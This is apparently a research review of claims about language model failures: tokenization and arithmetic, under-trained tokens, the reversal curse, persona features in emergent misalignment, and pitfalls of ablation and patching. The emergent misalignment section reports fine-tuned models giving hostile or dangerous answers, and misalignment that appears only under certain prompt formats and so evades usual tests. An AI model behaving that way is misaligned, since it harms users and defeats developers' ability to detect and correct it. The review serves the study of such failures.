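When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer depends only on the two groups above it and possibly a carry. The last groups give 432 + 890 = 1,322, so the model can write 322 and carry 1. When digits are grouped from the left, the answer's extra digit shifts its groups out of line with those of the two numbers.

Singh and Strouse inserted commas into numbers to make the tokenizer group digits from the right, and accuracy improved greatly. Errors under the usual grouping followed regular patterns, which suggests the model was applying a systematic procedure to badly aligned groups. Adding commas is less disruptive than splitting a word into letters, because groups such as 765 and 432 are ordinary tokens and numbers with commas are common in text.

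The test gives good evidence that digit grouping contributed to errors in these models. However, the difference between the two groupings shrank in larger models, and a model could recover much of the lost accuracy by first rewriting the numbers with the better grouping. These results refine the claim, since they show that grouping makes addition harder but does not set a fixed limit on it.

### Tokens that models hardly ever saw in training

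The third claim concerns strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name that some older OpenAI models could not repeat. Developers may build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first and nearly absent from the second gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts that token's embedding, so the model receives a vector with almost no learned meaning.

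In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this explanation to find such tokens. They looked for embeddings that appeared undertrained, then prompted the model to repeat the corresponding strings. They found tokens that failed this test in many models.

Singh and Strouse tested digit grouping more directly, by changing how the digits were grouped while keeping the sums the same. Land and Bartolo did not vary how often a model encountered a token in training, but their explanation that under-trained tokens cause failures has held up better. They used a model's weights to predict which strings would cause trouble, and the predictions worked across model families. This confirms their explanation in this sense, although failing to repeat a string is a narrower problem than the bizarre replies that made these tokens famous.

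Under-trained tokens do not explain the "strawberry" error. Fu and colleagues found almost no relation between the frequency of a word's tokens and errors in counting its letters, with correlations of −0.08 to −0.15.

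## The reversal curse blamed on left-to-right prediction

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer who B is, even when it has learned the names well. For example, a model whose only source was the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could learn to say who Tereshkova was and still be unable to name the first woman in space. This failure is called the reversal curse, and researchers usually blame it on models learning to predict text from left to right.

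### The failure in 2023

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, so that its original training text could not contain the answers. Thirty facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and thirty others put the description first. Each fact had 30 wordings. A third set gave other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly. In the last column, the fact was in the prompt and the model was not fine-tuned.

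| Order of the fact | Learned, asked in the same order | Learned, asked in reverse | In the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

In twelve training runs across four model sizes, models tested on reversed facts gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But GPT-3 could easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, because attention could pick out the name there. The curse therefore affects recall from the weights, and does not show that the model misunderstands what "is" means.

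Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of real celebrities, which it did correctly 79% of the time. For the 1,573 pairs it got right, they then asked for the parent's child, and it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

### Why learning A to B leaves B to A unchanged

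Berglund and colleagues only sketched an explanation, which later work filled in. When a model trains on "A is B":

1. It reads "A is" and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. Training raises the probability of B by adjusting how the model responds to A.
3. The model never has to predict A from B, because A came first.
4. A question about B needs exactly that prediction, and nothing has strengthened it.

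In the simplest possible model, a table of numbers $Y_{y,x}$ records how strongly input $x$ supports output $y$. One training step on "A is B" changes the table by

$$\Delta Y_{y,x} = \begin{cases}\eta\,(1-p(B)) & \text{if } x=A,\ y=B\\ -\eta\,p(y) & \text{if } x=A,\ y\neq B\\ 0 & \text{if } x\neq A,\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability and $\eta$ the step size. The link from A to B, $Y_{B,A}$, grows. The link from B to A, $Y_{A,B}$, is a separate number and stays where it was.

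*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero. The probability of the trained direction approaches one, while that of the reverse never rises above chance.

In principle, the model has learned enough to answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid B) = \frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

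If thirty names are equally common and each has its own description, the description identifies the name with certainty, but the model doesn't carry out this calculation. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) describe the problem as learning the joint probability of A and B in one order of prediction but not in another. They call it an inherent failure of next-token prediction that a larger model would not fix.

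### Supplying the missing direction

If the order of the training text causes the reversal curse, training on the reverse order as well should reduce it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once backwards, with names kept intact. Performance on reversal tasks improved greatly. This result fits the explanation but is a weak test of it, because the training data now includes the reversed fact.

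A stronger test has to separate word order from the meaning of the relation, since a model might fail because it never learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-style models from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", the models correctly answered "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time in the best conditions. They had to infer that answer, but A still came before B. Accuracy peaked at about 50% on "Who is the father of B?", even though the text had stated the answer outright. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. This is good evidence that word order matters more than the relation's meaning, at least in small models.

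### Changing what the model has to predict

Other researchers kept the order of the facts and changed the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. The two models differ in other ways too, but fine-tuning Llama with a new objective raised its score by about 70 points.

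Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, worked out which part of such objectives does the work. They compared two kinds of training. In one, a model without a causal mask fills in blanks. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a copy of the sentence with a blank in it and then predicts the complete sentence. If the blank hides A, the model has to predict A with B already in view. They then repeated the training without ever hiding A:

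| Test facts | Fill in blanks, no causal mask | Left to right, after a copy with blanks | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The outcome depended on whether the model ever had to work out A from the rest of the sentence. The causal mask can't decide the outcome, because a model with the mask could learn to reverse facts and a model without it could fail.

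Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the repaired models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries rather than as one piece of knowledge. The models' internal vectors for the two stayed far apart, and a linear classifier detected no consistent step from one to the other, though their test could have missed a more complicated connection.

### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models fill in missing words in any order, so they offer another way to test the claim about left-to-right prediction. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) accept that these models reverse facts better but argue that the training objective only partly explains why. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches the model to find A when B is on the right, which need not help it answer "B is ___", where B is on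 the left.

Their explanation is that the two arrangements share a stored link. In a one-layer model, B adds $\alpha\,Y_{A,B}$ to the score for A, where $\alpha$ is the attention that the blank pays to B. Encodings of relative position, such as RoPE and ALiBi, affect $\alpha$ but leave $Y_{A,B}$ alone. Older encodings that add a position vector to each token make the link itself depend on position, so they should transfer less. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order only, within sequences of ten tokens:

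| Model | Trained order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion, learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Diffusion, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The three diffusion models had the same objective but very different results, so some design feature matters too. Training LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on one order also raised the probability of the reversed answer, although that probability stayed below the one for the trained direction.

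However, diffusion models also show the reversal curse. *DiffER* (2026) found that they recalled a fact almost perfectly when asked "Who is A's parent?" but did much worse when asked "Whose child is A?". It also found that they split names that span several tokens, treating "Harry" and "Potter" as unconnected pieces.

### A failure to bind names to concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, proposed a different explanation. They suspected that a transformer forms one internal representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it is about to produce the name, and fails to connect the two. They also suspected that learning about one person interferes with the representations of people with similar names.

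To test this, they replaced names with a separate learned vector for each entity. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on many facts in both orders, and on the test facts in one order only. The score was the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best results at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance, but random guessing would score close to zero. When each entity had a two-token name instead, accuracy was 0.0% regardless of model depth.

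Wang and Sun then built a model that reads names but predicts the internal representation of the next entity rather than its name. It could reverse facts, though less well when it had more layers or when more entities shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that kept similar names apart helped considerably, and both results fit their explanation. But Wang and Sun had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would form, so the design isn't a general remedy. And if the models of Coda-Forno and colleagues do store each direction of a fact separately, a model doesn't need a unified concept to answer correctly.

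### Reversal without reversed facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, left both the architecture and the next-token objective alone. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on forward facts about 100 invented couples, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". For each couple, they added two sentences that seem to say nothing new:

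- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then answered about half of the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. No training sentence had required the model to produce Alice's name from Bob's.

Their theory for one-layer models rests on a known tendency of training to settle on simple weight matrices. A small example shows the idea. Let the columns stand for inputs A and B and the rows for outputs A and B:

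$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The forward fact sets the lower-left entry to 1, the two identity statements set the diagonal entries to 1, and $x$ is the missing reverse link, from B to A. The nuclear norm, a standard measure of complexity, is about 2.24 when $x=0$ and falls to its minimum of 2 when $x=1$, so a preference for simplicity fills in the reverse link. Without the identity statements, the simplest matrix has zeros everywhere except the lower left, so $x$ stays at 0.

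One could object that "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" comes close to stating the reversed fact, with a description in place of Bob's name. The plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in Llama. The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and about 10% for three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's view that names are part of the problem. Changing the strength of weight decay alone moved the score between 12% and 55%.

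### Newer models and reasoning before answering

Models from 2025 still showed a milder version of the failure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could complete in their original context. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. This gap isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's in 2023, because many Wikipedia facts probably appear elsewhere in both orders, whereas few texts mention a celebrity's mother first and then the celebrity.

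Thinking before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. By contrast, *RECALL* (2025) cited earlier work to say that the curse persisted in models capable of step-by-step reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues also found no disadvantage for reversed questions in multiple choice. They conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. That doesn't follow, because the answer options put A in the prompt. A model can check whether each option leads to B, using only the A-to-B link it learned in training. Thinking might help in the same way, if the model comes up with candidates and checks them.

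*Distilling Directional Verification* (October 2026) deliberately adds parent-to-child answers to the training data. To find a parent's famous child, a teacher model scores how well the parent's name follows each candidate child's name, and a second model is trained on the best candidates. Models trained without any parent-to-child answers stayed below 3% accuracy, even when they practised filling in blanks in any order. Models evidently still don't store the reverse of a fact in their weights unless they are trained on answers in that direction.

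### The objective and the architecture

Later work has refined the claim that next-token training causes the reversal curse. Several teams have produced the failure by training models on facts in only one order, such as "A is B", and changing the prediction targets can remove it in the same model. But a left-to-right model can learn to predict A from B if its training examples require it, so the direction of reading is not decisive. Position encoding, the length of names and the other sentences in the training data also affect how far a fact transfers.

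Two results refute the claim that the architecture makes the failure unavoidable. Under a causal mask, Wang and Sun's transformers reversed facts about entities without names, and Ma and colleagues' Llama did so with ordinary names. These results also count against Kitouni and colleagues' stronger claim that the failure is inherent in next-token prediction. As with position bias, changing the training data can alter the outcome even when the architecture stays the same. It is still unknown whether that would work for long names in a large model trained on ordinary text.

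## Emergent misalignment blamed on an internal persona

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This is surprising because the model learns more from its training examples than a person would, whereas in the reversal curse it learns less.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The team then asked the model open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below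 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

The failure is confirmed, but its rate depended heavily on the questions and also on the model. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They got 6.6% when they repeated the Qwen experiment.

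Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code, and the other had the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

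### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is most active.

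The OpenAI team used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 whose activity had increased after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, then tested which could change the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get round a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other top features concerned sarcasm.

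Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found something similar in 2025 without an autoencoder. They computed a direction by subtracting a model's average internal vector over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models fine-tuned on different datasets gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

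Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation that they called plausible:

1. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones.
2. Fine-tuning then favours bad answers on one topic. Strengthening a malicious character makes those answers more likely, so it reduces the training error.
3. The character brings other behaviours with it, and these appear on other topics.

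The explanation combines three claims that each need separate evidence: the feature tracks the failure, changing the feature changes the failure, and the feature is the reason the fine-tuning generalised.

### The feature as a warning sign

In OpenAI's experiments, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is slightly circular, because the team had picked the feature partly for its increase in some of the same models. Mixing good and bad training examples gave better evidence. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

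Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models from three families. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to get around a model's rules became more active in all four, while features for refusal and safety became less active. However, most of the 200 features whose activity increased most had no apparent connection with alignment, and how much a feature's activity increased didn't predict whether the feature could cause misalignment.

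Another proposed warning sign, a sudden change of direction in the fine-tuned weights, has held up less well. Turner and colleagues had reported such a change around the time that misalignment appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice and found that these changes did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

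The first claim is confirmed for groups of features in the models studied. A developer who sees these features rise after fine-tuning has good reason to test the model further. If they don't rise, that is weaker evidence of safety, because misalignment can depend on the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the usual test, but 25% of the time when an instruction told it to write its answer as a Python string. A developer who measured the features only on ordinary prompts could miss the misalignment in a model like this.

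### Strengthening and weakening the feature

To test the second claim, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its internal vectors as it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $h$ is a token's vector, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

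Vetter and colleagues applied the same limit to their four models. They steered versions fine-tuned on harmless data, using features whose labels suggested a link with misalignment:

| Model | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning | Highest from steering one feature | Features that caused misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7 of 39 |
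| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7% | 16.3% | 5 of 25 |

Random features from the same pool almost never worked. In the three models the team checked, their best rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The effect is therefore specific to certain features, although about four in five of the chosen ones did nothing.

Weakening a feature gave less consistent results. Weakening one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1% for all three fine-tuning datasets. But weakening the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. A feature that can produce misalignment is evidently not always the one responsible for it after fine-tuning.

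OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined features that became less active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned version of the model. However, weakening features of this kind in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it.

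The claim that all such models share one misalignment direction has held up worst. It is false even for models trained from the same original model. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

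The format of the training data explains some of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code while keeping its content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the old one. Studies that use only advice datasets may therefore exaggerate how much misaligned models have in common.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three advice datasets in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on each and ranked the attention heads by how far they pushed the model towards its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five every time. They then replaced the outputs of all five with those of the original model:

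| Bad advice about | Unaltered | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the top five heads beat all ten random sets for each dataset. These heads clearly contribute to the failure but don't account for all of it, particularly in the medical model.

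Directions can also transfer weakly between more distantly related models. Drake and Eberstadt transferred a direction between two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their original training. It produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The choice of layer also matters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found almost no effect from steering Qwen3.5-27B at layers 24 and 25.

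Later work therefore confirms the second claim within individual models and refines it across models. A developer could use steering to reduce this kind of misalignment if the direction comes from the same model and similar training data, and if further tests show that it works. But steering should not count as removing the cause. When Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from an already misaligned Qwen2.5-14B as it ran, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared.

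Retraining has similar limits. Wang and colleagues cut GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues also saw a rapid recovery at first, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the effect largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 harmless examples. It then passed the usual test but gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction.

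### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The third claim is the hardest to test because a feature can control misalignment without being the reason it spread. The simplest rival explanation is that a general rule is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and the second rule doesn't require the model to recognise the topic.

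Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution is more efficient and more stable, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate in several ways while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. None of the resulting models learned the advice equally well with meaningfully less misalignment elsewhere. The search was small, so a narrower solution may still exist. The two explanations are also compatible, since a malicious character that the model already knows could make the general solution easy to learn.

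Nadaf's study comes closest to testing whether the persona causes emergent misalignment. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the study gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful. The difference between the model's internal vectors under the two prompts gave a small set of persona directions for each of four topics, including code. The sets for different topics had an overlap score of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random sets, so the shared structure was in the model before the harmful fine-tuning.

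Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misalignment on other topics fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. This supports the third claim less strongly than it appears to, because the model also stopped giving bad advice on the topic it was training on, with its score for doing so falling from 0.902 to zero. If the model never learned to give bad advice on that topic, the experiment can't show why the behavior would have spread to others.

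In a second intervention, Nadaf prevented the weight updates from writing along the persona directions but left the internal vectors alone. Misalignment was 26.6%, almost the same as the 26.7% without the restriction. Fine-tuning can evidently cause misalignment without strengthening those directions so directly.

When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the persona while training them on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along random directions did not raise it. The result probably differs from Nadaf's because Nadaf removed the persona direction instead of steering against it. If a vector has a persona component of 3, removing the direction sets that component to 0, whereas steering by −5 leaves −2. Training can compensate for the steering by pushing the component back up, and that push may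 remain when the steering stops.

The amount of misalignment also depends on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals fixed. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, they found 3.4% misalignment with LoRA and 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. They suggest that the small addition has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so training relies on the persona as a shortcut. This can't be the whole explanation, because bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even when all the weights could change.

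Experiments with training data also provide evidence both for and against the persona explanation. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the persona features, then fine-tuned models on the documents they found. This strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. But in the three cases where they tested behaviour, the documents did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did produce it, at rates of up to 10.8%. Strengthening the feature through training was therefore not enough to reliably cause misalignment, although the models trained on raw documents are hard to judge because they often produced something like web text instead of answers.

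The question-and-answer format may be the missing factor. Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human-written answers to chemistry questions, and the most downvoted answers produced more of it than the most upvoted. Li and colleagues found that changing a dataset's format from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues also argue against a general evil persona. They measured the distance from each of several hundred test prompts to the average training prompt inside the original model. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told four models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. But in Olmo-3.1-32B it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the contrast doesn't hold for every model. The correlation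 with distance also doesn't rule out a persona, which could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

The educational control first suggested that implied intentions matter, but later results show that an innocent reason for writing insecure code can limit when misalignment appears without reliably preventing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational data still write insecure code about as often as the misaligned models. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. In Nadaf's tests of Qwen2.5-14B, the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the version trained on ordinary insecure code.

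Researchers therefore disagree about whether a persona explains the generalisation. Developers cannot safely assume that suppressing a persona feature during training will stop bad behaviour learned on a narrow task from spreading to others, and in some conditions suppression makes the result worse.

A more convincing experiment would block the persona while still letting the model learn to give bad advice on one topic. If the misalignment then stayed within that topic, the persona would be a good explanation for the spread. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test of a rival explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Researchers would train the model on harmful data while preserving the differences between the answers it originally gave as different characters. If the assistant still became malicious, that damage would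 not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

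## How causal tests on model internals mislead

Most of the evidence about persona features came from changing something inside a model and checking how its answers changed. Researchers have found several ways such experiments mislead. Many of the cases involve one circuit in GPT-2 Small that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023.

The circuit completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The correct answer is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In Wang's account, one group of attention heads signals the position of the repeated name, and a later group, the name movers, uses this signal to copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

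### Scores that depend on the ablation

Wang's team tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it. They compared the logits of the two names (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) and calculated how much of the full model's preference for the right name remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{circuit's logit for right name} - \text{for wrong name}}{\text{full model's logit for right name} - \text{for wrong name}}.$$

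The circuit scored 87% when Wang's team replaced each part of the model outside it with that part's average value over similar sentences containing three different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes in method. They tried copying values from a single such sentence, ablating the connections between parts instead of the parts themselves, and ablating at every word position.

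Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the whole model did. Others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher. *Case Studies*, a web page that grades published claims about model internals, summarises these results as a drop below 50% under other methods and omits the changes that raised the score.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's margin in favor of the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Scores also varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual ones.

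The choice of ablation matters because each kind deletes different information. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros deletes that too, so to pass the test a circuit must determine that a name is needed as well as select the right one, which is all it has to do when tested with averages.

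Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can determine whether a connection counts as part of a circuit. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carried only information about position, which was the same for every input. The connection counted as part of the circuit when the researchers replaced its values with zeros, which destroyed that information, but not when they used values from another input, which preserved it. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly once they used the same ablation that defined it.

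Researchers can check a causal result by treating the ablation method as part of the claim, repeating the test with at least one other reasonable ablation method, and reporting the spread across prompts as well as the average. By that standard, later work has refined the claim about the GPT-2 circuit, which reproduces most of the model's average preference only under some definitions of the task.

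### States the model never enters

Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so they may behave differently than in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this distorts the choice between circuits of equal size. They compared pairs of circuits that four automatic methods had found for four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

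Faithfulness was often a less reliable way to rank circuits when the replacement values were zeros. Geng and colleagues altered a known circuit for completing a range of years and compared the altered versions in pairs. Faithfulness favoured the worse version in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

To find the cause, the researchers restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices. They had selected both the cases and the signals, so this shows that altered inputs can cause the error, but not how often this happens. Their measure of good behaviour also ran each circuit with replaced signals, so altered inputs could still affect it.

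Patching can create a more surprising error when it changes only one direction in a vector instead of the whole vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three internal values:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Patching the run with input 5 into the run with input 1, along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the internal values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The two runs differ along this diagonal only because of $h_1$, but the patch writes the difference into both $h_1$ and $h_2$.

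The patch has exactly the effect an experimenter would hope for, but neither value carries the signal in normal use. The patch activates a dormant path by making $h_2$ equal to 2, which no input ever does.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used an automatic search to find a single direction that carried the order of the two names. They searched the internal values of the feed-forward step in layer 8, which Wang's team had found unimportant, and the residual vector leaving that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

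| What they patched | Inside the feed-forward step | Vector leaving layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the values at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

A direction inside the feed-forward step counts as disconnected if the step's output weights map it to zero. A direction in the vector leaving layer 8 counts as disconnected if the three main name movers cannot read it. Removing the disconnected part of the feed-forward direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole step did not reproduce the effect at all. The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the team replaced the step's weights with random numbers.

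Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the small network, part of the direction along $h_3$ is disconnected by the same definition. Without that part, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, although $h_3$ carries the signal. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failed search rather than an illusion.

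Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of about half the preference is significant for a single part, because several such parts could change the answer. They concede that the small network can be described in rotated coordinates that swap the genuine and illusory directions. Their argument therefore depends on attention heads and feed-forward steps being the right units of explanation.

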